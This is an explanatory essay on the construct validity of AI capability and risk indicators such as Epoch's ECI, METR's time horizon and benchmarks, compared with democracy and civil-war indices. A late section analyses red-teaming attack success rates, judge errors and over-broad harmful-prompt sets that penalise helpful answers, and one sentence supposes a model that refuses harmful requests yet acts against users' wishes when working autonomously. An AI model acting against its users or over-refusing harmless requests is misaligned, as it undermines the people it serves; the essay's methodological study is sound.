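# Construct validity of quantitative indicators for AI risk and progress: lessons from democracy and conflict indices

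## Constructs, indicators and the evidence that links them

Construct validity, or validity for short, is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of something that nobody can observe directly. Psychologists developed the idea for mental tests, to ask whether an intelligence test measures intelligence or only skill at taking the test. Political scientists then applied it to numbers that rate how democratic a country is or how violent its wars are. The same question now applies to the numbers that governments, companies and forecasters use to track artificial intelligence (AI). The unobservable attribute, such as democracy, the capability of an AI system or the risk it poses, is called the *construct*. An *indicator* is a rule that turns observations into a score for the construct, and an *index* is an indicator that combines several others.

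Two well-known indicators of AI progress show very different trends. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for general capability estimated from a model's results on many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Plotted against time, the scores lie close to a straight line. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, found a linear rise in estimated capability even though its statistical model contained no information about time. The evaluation organisation METR uses the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fitted the time horizons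 of models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a later METR update on public models, reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

The two curves rank models in mostly the same order but show different gaps between them. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If that held exactly, a model *E* points ahead of another would have a horizon 2^(*E*/5) times as long. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the 20 points between them would amount to four doublings, or a horizon 16 times as long. Linear growth in ECI points would therefore be exponential growth in hours. In a study of whether progress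 has sped up, Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the time horizon, which turns the exponential into something close to a straight line.

Figures from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, bring out how much the choice matters. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later, had one of about twelve. Counted in hours, that single update added more than the whole previous history of AI. Counted in doublings it was about one and a quarter, or some six ECI points. (Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the twelve hours literally, since the 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66.)

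### What a scale allows

Temperature can illustrate three types of measurement scale. On an *ordinal scale*, such as cold, warm and hot, only the order is meaningful, so we can't tell whether the step from cold to warm equals the step from warm to hot. On an *interval scale*, equal steps in the score mean equal steps in the attribute, so a rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as a rise from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero on the Celsius scale is only the freezing point of water. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, which makes it a *ratio scale*, so 300 kelvin is twice as hot as 150. Any claim that AI progress is accelerating needs at least an interval scale, and a claim that one system is "twice as capable" as another needs a ratio scale.

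Hours are a ratio scale of time, so a ten-hour task takes twice as long as a five-hour task. Whether a system that can complete the longer task is twice as capable is a separate question, which measuring time cannot settle. Similarly, 2,000 war deaths are twice as many as 1,000, but that does not make the war twice as much of a war.

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, but it warns that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. The essay *General capability* objects that the equal spacing comes from the modelling assumptions, much as it does for IQ, where going from 85 to 100 is not really the same gain in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. The objection seems right. It doesn't change how the models rank, but it means that neither curve can show on its own whether AI progress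 is steady or explosive, because the answer also depends on what people mean by "capability".

### From a word to a score

*Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) sets out a four-level framework for this kind of problem, which political scientists still use. The top level is the *background concept*, the whole range of meanings that people attach to a word. From these a researcher picks out a *systematized concept*, usually an explicit definition. The third level is the *indicator*, and the fourth is the *scores* it produces for particular cases. Researchers can also work back up the levels, revising the indicator or even the definition when a score looks odd.

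The background concept of democracy, for example, covers free elections, majority rule, the protection of minorities and, for some people, social equality. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) uses five definitions and publishes an index for each. Its electoral index focuses on elections and related freedoms, while its liberal index also includes limits on the executive, the rule of law and individual liberties. V-Dem's indicators are detailed questions, mostly answered by country experts, typically five or more per question. It combines the answers into an index from 0 to 1. In 2025 the United States scored 0.74 on electoral democracy and 0.57 on liberal democracy, down from 0.84 and 0.75 the year before.

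The same levels apply to software engineering ability. The background concept includes writing new code, finding faults in old code, working out what a customer wants and getting along with colleagues. METR's tasks imply a much narrower systematized concept, the ability to complete self-contained, well-specified work that a program can check, without prior knowledge of the project. The indicator is the time horizon, which METR obtains by comparing an AI system's successes with the time that skilled people need for the same tasks. The score for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes. Epoch AI has another indicator, a software engineering version of the ECI that it scales to match the general index, which may or may not measure the same concept.

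Separating the levels helps distinguish disputes over the definition from disputes over the measure. Suppose a reader finds 0.57 too low for a country that holds competitive elections. The reader might think that courts and executive oversight do not belong in a definition of democracy. More data will not resolve that dispute, though the reader can use the electoral index instead. Or the reader might accept the definition but suspect that V-Dem's experts rate the government lower because they dislike it. Evidence can help resolve that dispute, such as ratings by other experts or records of what the government did. Adcock and Collier confine validation to disputes over the measure and treat disputes about the background concept as "important but separate".

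With AI, the separation is harder to maintain because the definitions are less specific. Epoch AI describes what the ECI captures as "a broad, underlying capability useful across many tasks", which rules out very little. METR (2026), a note by one of the main contributors to the time-horizon paper, considers whether a system with a three-year horizon would carry out a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager or with none. It concludes that there is no right answer because METR's tasks involve no back-and-forth with a human, so better measurement would not settle the question.

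### Random error, bias and reliability

Even with an agreed definition, scores can contain *random error*, which scatters them in no particular direction and tends to cancel out over many cases, or *bias*, which pushes them the same way every time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested both on the human completion times that METR uses as task lengths. Treating those times as uncertain instead of exactly known widened the confidence intervals of the models' horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3, up or down. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all task lengths by the same factor shifts the whole curve without changing its growth rate. A bias that grows with task length would change the growth rate, but ErnestScribbler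 lacked the data to test for one. METR may have had stronger professionals attempt the harder tasks, which could produce such a bias.

*Reliability* is freedom from random error. A reliable indicator gives the same score when someone applies it again, but it may still be invalid. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos heavy is reliable, and a model that has memorised a benchmark's answers will get the same high score on every run.

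Whether a valid score must also be reliable depends partly on how "valid" is used. Some of the methodologists whom Adcock and Collier discuss tie validity to bias alone, so a noisy score can be valid if it is right on average. Others hesitate to call very noisy scores valid. Adcock and Collier concentrate on bias. For single AI models, the stricter usage is probably more useful. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and an estimate that is right on average is little help to someone deciding what to entrust to that model.

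### Kinds of evidence

Adcock and Collier counted 37 adjectives that scholars had used with "validity", such as "face" and "nomological". They proposed treating validity as a single concept with several kinds of evidence for it.

*Content validation* checks whether the indicator covers all of the concept as defined, and nothing else. An index of electoral democracy that ignored whether women can vote would omit something essential, while a coding test full of trivia about the history of programming languages would include something irrelevant. This work is mostly reasoning about concepts and needs no statistics.

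*Convergent validation* checks that an indicator agrees with other measures of the same construct, and *discriminant validation* checks that it differs from measures of other constructs. If a democracy index followed national income as closely as it followed other democracy indices, one would suspect that it was partly measuring wealth. Indicators of the same construct can also agree because they share a distortion. The ECI and the time horizon both appear to speed up in 2024, but *General capability* points out that test designers write benchmarks with the current models in mind, which may distort both indicators in the same way.

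*Nomological validation* assumes a well-supported causal theory and checks whether the scores fit its predictions. Political scientists have found that democracies very rarely fight one another, so an index would be less credible if the countries it classed as democracies often did. A researcher who validated an index this way could not then use it to prove the same finding, because the argument would be circular. AI has few settled theories to use for this purpose. The best candidate is perhaps that more training computation makes a model more capable, but much of the evidence for that consists of benchmark scores and similar measures.

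All this would matter less if there were a *criterion*, a trusted direct measure of the construct. Survey researchers sometimes have one, as when they compare people's answers about whether they voted with official voting records. No such record exists for how democratic a country is. Trials in real workplaces provide a partial criterion for AI capability. Nothing comes close for the risk of an AI catastrophe, because the event that would confirm or refute the estimates has not happened.

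### The main measures and who relies on them

The following political measures and AI indicators recur in the debate.

| Measure | Construct | How the score comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Polity | Democracy and autocracy | Researchers code how a country chooses its leaders, what limits their power and how open political competition is, on a scale from −10 to +10. |
| Freedom House | Political rights and civil liberties | Analysts for this US non-profit rate each country every year, with up to 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties. |
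| V-Dem | Several definitions of democracy | Country experts answer detailed questions, and a statistical model combines their answers. |
| Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) | Armed conflict | Researchers in Sweden count deaths from news and other reports. A conflict involving a state enters the data at 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year. |
| ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data) | Political violence and protest | Coders log single events by date, place and participants, with no minimum number of deaths. |
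| Benchmark | Ability in some field | An AI system attempts a fixed set of tasks, and the score is usually the share it gets right. |
| ECI | General AI capability | Epoch AI estimates one score per model from results on many benchmarks. |
| Time horizon | Ability to complete long tasks | METR relates an AI system's success rate to the time people need for each task. |
| Safety grades | Quality of a company's safety practices | Reviewers give AI companies marks, as in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. |
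| Expert probabilities | Risk, or the date of a milestone | Surveys ask researchers or forecasters how likely a stated outcome is. |
| Incident databases | Harm from AI | Editors collect reports of harms and near misses, largely from the press. |
| Compute thresholds | Potential for dangerous capability | A rule singles out models whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations, such as 10^25 in the EU's AI Act. |

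V-Dem is the largest of the democracy projects. According to its *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), it has more than 4,200 contributing experts and covers over 600 attributes for 202 countries and territories since 1789.

Some of these scores are used to decide where money goes. The Millennium Challenge Corporation's *Selection Criteria and Methodology Report for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) explains how this US aid agency chooses countries for grants. A country must score above 25 out of 60 on personal freedom. It must also either score above 17 out of 40 on government accountability or beat the median of its income group on control of corruption. A country that misses one of these "hard hurdles" fails the scorecard, however well it does on the rest of the 22 indicators. Devex's *Millennium Challenge Corporation changes country selection criteria* reports that hundreds of millions of dollars are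 at stake. The agency lists Freedom House as a data source for civil liberties and V-Dem as a source for part of its employment indicator. It calls its indicators "proxy measures", and its board can weigh other information. For a pass mark to work, a scale only has to rank countries near the mark correctly.

Other users mainly want an overview. The Congressional Research Service's *Democracy in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025) shows the US Congress the Freedom House and V-Dem indices alongside two others. The METR chart has a similar role for AI. The explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes it as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a synthesis of research on AI capabilities and risks. Companies also use such scores on their own models. Anthropic applied an ECI-style score in the safety-policy evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, according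 to the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Regulators use compute thresholds to decide which developers must do extra testing and reporting.

Forecasting is the most demanding use of these numbers, because an extrapolation depends on the distances between scores as well as their order. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports. Cotra used the doubling rate to predict a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, and by March thought the forecast much too conservative. METR's note on limitations describes how sensitive longer extrapolations can be. In the AI Futures Project's model at the time, changing one parameter, which sets how far growth outpaces a plain exponential, could move the arrival of the first fully automated coder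 anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

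## Reviews of definitions: what indicators leave out and what they let in

Content validation is the easiest check to run on an indicator because it needs no new data, only the definition and the scoring rules. In *Conceptualizing and Measuring Democracy*, Munck and Verkuilen (2002) ran this check on the most widely used democracy indices of the time. Most of the faults they found have counterparts in AI benchmarks, and later reviewers still use their criteria.

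### The audit of democracy indices

Munck and Verkuilen divide building an index into three tasks. *Conceptualization* is choosing the attributes that make up democracy and arranging them logically. *Measurement* is finding indicators for each attribute and giving each indicator a scale. *Aggregation* is deciding how far to combine the results, and by what rule.

A definition of democracy can include things that are not part of democracy or omit something essential. It can also be redundant, counting the same thing twice, as an index would if it scored "fair elections" and "no ballot fraud" as separate attributes. Conflation means putting different things in one category. Freedom House's civil liberties scale combines the rule of law, civil society and parts of good governance, according to the National Research Council's *Measuring Democracy*, a chapter by a committee of scholars for the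 US Agency for International Development (USAID). USAID manages its democracy programmes under these same headings, but it can't tell from the combined score which of them has changed.

Munck and Verkuilen also judged Freedom House's definition too broad because it included features of a market economy. Researchers can't use such an index to test whether democracy and free markets go together, because the score already includes market features. Polity's definition was too narrow because it left out participation. Its data go back about 200 years, a period in which many countries extended the vote to poor men and then to women, but its scores don't reflect that change.

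Munck and Verkuilen credited index makers with stating their definitions openly, and praised a few for how they handled particular tasks. But they concluded that no index handled all three tasks satisfactorily, and that there was "a lot of room for improvement" in the definitions and their logic. Index makers also rarely tested whether their scores were valid, and many withheld the component scores that others would have needed to test them.

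One difficulty is a trade-off between covering a concept well and scoring it consistently. In *Measuring Democratic Governance*, a chapter in a World Bank book, Munck points out that many indicators record formal institutions, such as the constitutional rules on elections. Anyone can check the rules, but politicians do not always follow them. An indicator of how politicians actually behave would cover the concept better, but researchers would be less likely to agree on the score. AI benchmarks involve the same trade-off. Two people will mark a multiple-choice test identically, but most jobs require other kinds of work.

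Munck also criticises the early version of the US aid programme that the Millennium Challenge Corporation runs. The programme was meant to identify democracies, on the idea that they use aid better. But its selection method did not capture the concept of democracy or guarantee that the countries it picked would be democratic.

Møller and Skaaning (2021), in *Varieties of Measurement*, used similar criteria to audit three newer indices. The Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index has 60 indicators, some of which cover political culture and how actively citizens take part in public life. Its publisher argues that democracy withers when citizens lose interest. Møller and Skaaning reply that this would make public engagement a cause of democracy rather than a part of it. The Bertelsmann Transformation Index, from a German foundation, mixes how democratic a country is with how stable its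 democracy is. By contrast, a dataset by the political scientists Boix, Miller and Rosato uses a thin definition and classifies each country as democratic or not for each year.

All three indices lacked transparency. The Economist Intelligence Unit publishes neither its indicator scores nor the names of its experts. Boix, Miller and Rosato set several conditions for a democracy but do not record which condition each autocracy failed. The audit recommends two alternatives, V-Dem and the Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy. Skaaning helped to build both, which is a reason for caution about the recommendation, but readers can check most of the criticisms against the indices' published documentation.

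### Thin and full definitions

Most political scientists define democracy by its procedures, above all competitive elections, but disagree about what else to require. The National Research Council illustrates this by asking when the United States became a democracy. If contested multiparty elections are enough, the date is 1796, since George Washington ran unopposed in 1789 and 1792. If slavery rules a country out, it is 1865. If women must have the vote, it is 1920, and if black citizens in the South must be able to vote in practice, it is 1965. Definitions that all sound reasonable can therefore give dates almost 170 years apart for the same country, even with perfect information about it.

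A thin definition is attractive mainly because it is easy to apply. Its defenders, whom Ingham and Wiens (2020) quote in *Defining 'democracy'*, say it allows "clear and stark" coding rules that leave nothing to the coder's opinion. It also leaves more questions open for research. For example, many scholars think good governance is a likely result of democracy, but they can test this only if the index does not already count good governance as part of democracy.

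The drawback is that the findings may not answer the question people were asking. Ingham and Wiens give the example of Przeworski and colleagues, who defined democracy as contested elections and found no support for the claim that democracy undermines investment. Some of the work they were answering was about workers gaining influence over economic policy through trade unions and labour parties, and did not mention elections. If elections affect investment only by giving ordinary people more influence, the finding is still relevant. But elections might also affect investment in other ways, for instance by making governments more predictable. Elections could then raise investment even though popular influence lowered it, as the earlier work claimed. A valid measure of elections can't establish whether popular influence lowers investment, even if elections and popular influence always occur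 together.

Fuller definitions come closer to what most people mean by democracy, and donor agencies tend to prefer them for that reason. But when an index has many parts, a country can make up for failing at one by doing well at the others. Møller and Skaaning compare two countries in the 2019 Democracy Index. Singapore scored 6.02 out of 10, which made it a "flawed democracy", and Guinea-Bissau scored 2.63, which made it authoritarian. Yet Guinea-Bissau's recent elections had arguably been more contested. Singapore has a well-run state, and the index adds that to the total. (How much such results depend on the choice of weights is a separate matter, which requires recalculating the index.)

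The Lexical Index avoids part of this problem by adding one requirement at a time. The steps run from no elections, through multiparty and then competitive elections, to votes for all men, votes for women and finally political liberties. A country can't reach a higher step by doing well on something else. Readers who favour a thin definition can count any country with competitive elections as a democracy, while others can require a higher step. This works because the requirements build on one another, which isn't true of everything that people want from a democracy. The definition is still disputed, and *Midiendo la democracia* (Freidenberg and Gilas, 2026) criticises minimalist definitions and proposes another multidimensional index.

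### A review of 445 AI benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) is the closest thing to such an audit for AI, though it is much larger and necessarily shallower. The review started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a language model, screened them down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read the remaining articles and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark and reported how language models performed on it.

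For each benchmark, the reviewers recorded what its makers wanted to measure (the "phenomenon", which corresponds to the construct), the tasks, the scoring method and the makers' claims. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the tasks are word problems from school mathematics, and an answer counts only if it exactly matches the right one.

Of the 445 benchmarks, 78.2% came with a definition of the phenomenon. The reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, often because the term has several possible meanings, as "harmlessness" does. About 41% of all the benchmarks therefore had a widely agreed definition. Some evidence of validity was given for 53.4%. Of the articles, 35.2% compared their benchmark with other benchmarks, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare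 results. For the rest, a reader can't easily tell whether a model's two-point lead is due to chance.

The review also found faults much like those in the democracy indices. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, so most leave out part of what the work involves. Some also measure unrelated skills. About a fifth require answers in a particular format, so a model can solve the problem and still lose marks for formatting. Reusing human exams can distort the content in less obvious ways. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles awkward numbers. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers define the phenomenon, test its parts separately and check whether other skills affect the score.

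The percentages are reliable enough to show that the problems are common, but not to support strong conclusions from differences of a few points. Two reviewers read each of 46 randomly chosen papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is what random answers would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean giving the same answer about 76% of the time. This score measures only random error, so it would not reveal whether machine-learning researchers as a group are too easy on benchmarks.

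More fundamentally, the review covers only what authors wrote in their articles. It shows that users often have no grounds for trusting a benchmark, but this doesn't give them grounds to distrust it. A benchmark may rank models correctly even if its makers never defined "reasoning", and its questions may be bad even if the paper defines the term well. Branford and Kraft (2026) therefore go too far in *The Benchmark Trap* when they conclude from the missing evidence that many benchmarks are "largely useless, misleading".

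The review covers articles from 2018 to 2024, so it includes neither the time horizon nor the ECI, which both appeared in 2025. It also leaves out tests that companies run internally. By the review's standards, the time horizon does better than most benchmarks in some ways, since METR reports uncertainty intervals and compares models with skilled people. It is weaker on realism, because METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs.

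### Bringing the four levels to AI

One remedy for poor definitions is to define concepts in a separate step. In 2025 Hanna Wallach and colleagues proposed doing so by adapting Adcock and Collier's framework to AI evaluation. In Branford and Kraft's summary, the proposal keeps the background concept and the systematized concept and calls the third level the *measurement instrument*, which produces the *measurements*. In an AI evaluation the instrument would include the questions, the instructions to the model and whatever marks the answers.

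"Mathematical ability", for example, can mean different things to different users of the same benchmark. A software engineer may want to know whether a model will calculate correctly in an accounting program, while a cognitive scientist may want to know whether it solves problems the way people do. Under the proposal, each would first write down a definition for their own purpose and then check whether the benchmark fits it. A claim that a benchmark is valid should therefore state the purpose, since the same benchmark might suit the engineer but be useless to the scientist, who needs to see how the model reached its answers.

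The framework does not guarantee a sensible definition. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of defining unsafe behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". Anyone could measure that with perfect accuracy, but it has nothing to do with safety. Readers could easily spot this mistake in a stated definition, but when a paper reports a safety score without defining safety, they may not notice that they and the author mean different things by "safe".

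### When two attack success rates measure the same thing

Chouldechova, Wallach and colleagues apply the framework to a common safety metric, the *attack success rate*. It comes from *red teaming*, in which testers try to get an AI system to do things its developer forbids, and it is the share of harmful requests for which they succeed. People use it to claim that one system is safer than another, or that a new safeguard works.

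Such a comparison is meaningful only if both rates estimate the same kind of quantity and each estimates it well. The paper calls these conditions *conceptual coherence* and *measurement validity*. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug survived, compared with 40% on the old one, but researchers followed the first group for two years and the second for three. The difference in survival could then be due to the shorter follow-up rather than the drug.

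Attack success rates have a similar problem, because they depend on how many responses the testers generate for each request. In one published comparison, a new method had a rate of 0.89 and an established one had 0.31. But the testers generated 392 responses per request for the new method and judged only the most promising one, which gives nearly the same result as counting any success. For the established method, they generated one response per request. If a system gives a harmful response with probability *p* on each try, the chance of at least one in *k* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 1% and *k* is 392, that chance is 98%.

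The number of tries can reverse a ranking. Suppose system A has a 1% chance of complying with any harmful request on any try, while system B always complies with 5% of the requests and never with the rest. With one try per request, A's rate is 1% and B's is 5%, so A looks safer. With 392 tries per request, A complies at least once with 98% of the requests, and B still complies with only 5%. Both ways of counting are valid, since one try is closer to an ordinary user asking for something harmful once, and many tries are closer to what a determined attacker can do. Anyone who publishes a rate needs to state whether it is based on one try or many, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often leave this unclear.

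Even when the counting is the same, the requests may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts that another team had written to violate AI companies' usage policies. Without any attack, the reported rates ran from 31% to 52%, depending on the system, and reached 80% or more in some categories. One prompt asks how subscriptions to adult websites work, which a model can explain without breaking any reasonable policy. Of the ten prompts about political activities, only one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. A system that answers such questions gets a worse safety score for being helpful. A definition of democracy that includes too much has the same effect, except that here the irrelevant content came from the test items.

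The judge that labels each response as harmful or harmless, often another AI model, can also distort the rate. Suppose it catches a share *t* of the truly harmful responses and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless ones. If the true rate is *a*, the measured rate will on average be *t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*). In an example from the paper, two systems with the same true rate of 50% have measured rates of 46% and 60% solely because of the judge's errors, even though it labels about 80% of each system's responses correctly. This happens if the judge catches 76% of the harmful responses from the first system and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, but catches 90% of the harmful responses from the second and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones.

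Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, had a distinctive way of responding safely that two judges often mistook for compliance, an error they rarely made with other models. Munck and Verkuilen ask whether a democracy index's indicators are equivalent across political systems, and a judge that misreads one model more than another fails the same test. The judge's overall accuracy doesn't show this difference. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting error rates separately for each AI system and correcting for them statistically where they differ a lot.

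Red teaming is still a valid way to find problems, because a single harmful response proves that the system can produce one, whatever the rate.

### Is risk too contested to define?

One could object that all these remedies begin with a definition, and that people will never agree on one for AI risk. Some mean biased or offensive output, some mean criminals using AI to break into computers, and others mean the loss of human control over AI. They also disagree about which of these matters most.

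People disagree about what democracy is, too. *Developing Democracy*, a paper from the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, calls it a classic "essentially contested" concept, on which there will probably never be a final consensus, yet reviews the many ways of measuring it. The National Research Council doubted that scholars would ever agree on the dimensions of democracy or on how to combine them. It advised USAID to track the components separately and, in the meantime, to look at concrete results, such as whether judges had become more independent. V-Dem publishes a separate index for each of five definitions. Researchers have therefore been able to measure democracy without agreeing on a definition, but no single number satisfies everyone.

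The precedent is weaker for AI risk because disputes about democracy have a common core, and AI risk has no obvious equivalent. According to Ingham and Wiens, every procedural definition of democracy requires competitive elections, and the argument is about what to add. Munck recommends starting from the way people gain access to government office, because scholars have reached a fair degree of consensus on that. The definitions of AI risk held by someone worried about biased hiring software and someone worried about human extinction may share no component, which would leave an index with ordered levels, like the Lexical Index, without a first level.

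The objection is therefore strong against an overall risk score but much weaker against narrower measures. Once testers specify which behaviour counts as harmful, which requests matter and how many tries an attacker gets, the attacker's chance of success is a definite quantity that they can estimate well or badly. People who care about other risks can define those too, for instance as the probability of a named event by a given date. But as with elections and popular influence, a low attack success rate is evidence about loss of control only if someone can show a connection between the two. A model might refuse every harmful request from its users and still act against their wishes when it works on its own.

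## Recalculating findings with other components, weights and cut-offs

Reviewing a definition can show that an index includes something outside the concept, but not whether anyone's conclusions depend on it. To find out, researchers change one choice in the index, such as a component, a weight or a cut-off, and recalculate the result with everything else the same. A finding is easier to believe if it holds after many such changes, but if it disappears, it may have resulted from the original choice rather than from what the index is meant to measure.

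### Violence inside a democracy index

Several studies found that countries in the middle of the Polity scale were more likely to have a civil war than full democracies or full dictatorships. Political scientists call these countries *anocracies* and describe the pattern as an inverted U. The usual explanation is that dictatorships crush rebellions and democracies offer peaceful ways to settle grievances, while the regimes in between do neither well.

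Vreeland (2008), in *The effect of political regime on civil war*, traced the link between anocracy and civil war to Polity's coding rules. Two of Polity's components cover how a country regulates political participation and how competitive that participation is. Both include a category for factional politics, described in the rules as "intense, hostile, and frequently violent", which can extend to civil war. The category lies in the middle of each scale, so violence itself moves a country's score towards the middle. The Center for Systemic Peace, which produces Polity, also treats an "interregnum", a collapse of central authority, as a sign of factionalism. In the version of Polity that most researchers use, a country in that state scores 0, the midpoint. When Vreeland removed the two components, the link disappeared.

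In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010) disputed the criticism. Their model forecasts civil wars and collapses of democracy two years ahead, and factionalism is its strongest predictor. They reasoned that if factionalism merely stood in for violence, its effect should shrink once the model included separate measures of violence and protest, but the effect did not shrink. The odds of instability were about 37 times as high in partial democracies with factional politics as in full autocracies (95% interval 13.5 to 101).

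That reply works better for forecasting than for explanation. Polity's coders may have noticed low-level violence that the added measures missed, in which case factionalism would still carry some of it. A forecaster has no reason to mind, since early violence is a useful warning of war. But someone who wants to know whether half-democratic institutions cause wars needs a measure of institutions that leaves the violence out. (Two of the article's authors, Gurr and Marshall, also had leading roles in building Polity.)

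V-Dem's more detailed data allow a cleaner test. Krishnarajan, Møller and colleagues (2016), in *Democracy, Democratization, and Civil War*, found the inverted U again with V-Dem's electoral democracy index and with two of its components, freedom of association and freedom of expression, neither of which includes an indicator of violence. With the clean elections component, the risk of war mostly fell as elections became cleaner. When they tested seven of that component's indicators separately, only electoral violence and government intimidation, the two that record violence, produced an inverted U.

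So Vreeland was right about the contamination, but it does not fully explain the inverted U. Countries that allow some freedom to organise and speak seem to have more conflict than those that allow none or a great deal. The comparison isn't exact, because Krishnarajan and colleagues count conflicts from 25 deaths a year, while Goldstone and colleagues require 1,000 deaths in total. Fjelde, Knutsen and Nygård (2020), in *Which institutions matter?*, add that freer elections do not reduce the risk of civil war unless a capable parliament or independent courts also constrain the leader, which a single democracy score would not show.

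AI indices can have the same kind of overlap. If a capability score includes hacking tests, it will correlate with the danger of AI-assisted hacking partly by construction. Anyone who wants to show that general capability brings that danger should first take the hacking tests out.

### Indices that correlate but disagree

Researchers can also replace the whole index. Casper and Tufis (2003), in *Correlation Versus Interchangeability*, tested an existing model of what makes countries democratic on more than 120 countries from 1951 to 1992. They ran it with different democracy indices that were highly correlated. Some findings held with every index, but most did not.

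This may seem surprising, but a correlation of 0.9 leaves more room for disagreement than it appears to. Suppose index A and index B correlate at 0.9, and A correlates with national income at 0.3. The correlation between B and income must then lie within

0.9 × 0.3 ± √[(1 − 0.9²)(1 − 0.3²)],

which runs from about −0.15 to 0.69. Income could therefore have a strong positive link with one index and a weak negative link with the other.

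Over the whole period since 1972, every pair of the democracy indices from V-Dem, Freedom House, Polity and Tatu Vanhanen correlates above 0.8. Most of this correlation comes from large, lasting gaps between countries, such as Norway and North Korea. Research on the causes of democracy often depends on smaller changes within countries, on which the indices agree less. Between 2010 and 2018, for example, Hungary's score fell sharply on V-Dem's and Freedom House's indices, stayed at the maximum on Polity and rose slightly on Vanhanen's, which uses only vote shares and turnout.

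Similarly, an AI benchmark that ranks old and new models in the expected order may still be a poor guide to which of two current models is better, or to what caused the improvement from old models to new ones.

### Adding and multiplying

An index maker must also choose how to combine the components. Adding them lets strength in one offset weakness in another, as Singapore's well-run state did in the Democracy Index. Multiplying them prevents this, because a score near zero on any component brings the whole product close to zero. Multiplication suits a definition that treats every attribute as necessary, like that of the political scientist Giovanni Sartori, while addition suits one that allows countries to be democratic in different ways.

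Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *V-Dem Methodology v16*, see merit in both adding and multiplying the components of electoral democracy. Multiplying makes sense because universal suffrage hardly matters if the government rigs the elections. But Switzerland before 1971 denied women the vote and was still less undemocratic than Italy under Mussolini, because women could organise, protest and read independent media. Adding the components gives a country credit for such freedoms. V-Dem's electoral democracy index is therefore the average of an additive part and a multiplicative part. The additive part weights clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression at 1/4 each, and elected officials and suffrage at 1/8 each. The multiplicative part is the product of all five components.

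Suppose a country scores 0.9 on four components but only 0.1 on clean elections. The additive part is 3/4 × 0.9 + 1/4 × 0.1 = 0.70. The multiplicative part is 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.07, and the average of the two is 0.38. The table compares this country with three others.

| Component scores | Additive | Multiplicative | V-Dem's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on all five | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
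| 0.9, but 0.1 on clean elections | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| 0.9, but 0.1 on suffrage | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| 0.65 on all five | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

The second and fourth countries get the same score, although one has free speech and sham elections and the other is mediocre at everything. Someone deciding where to send election observers would need the component scores.

Coppedge and colleagues report that their formula correlates at 0.94 to 0.99 with several alternatives, including pure addition, pure multiplication and a version that gives suffrage six times the weight of the other additive terms. This is reassuring about the broad ranking of countries, but less so for other uses, given what Casper and Tufis found. The formulas also produce different average scores, which matters when someone applies a cut-off. V-Dem's methodology treats 0.5 as roughly the point above which people tend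 to consider a country a minimal electoral democracy. The country with rigged elections scores well above 0.5 with addition but well below it with V-Dem's average.

The rule also affects comparisons between V-Dem's own indices. To get the liberal democracy index, V-Dem combines the electoral index *P* with a liberal component *L*:

¼*P*^1.585 + ¼*L* + ½*P*^1.585 × *L*.

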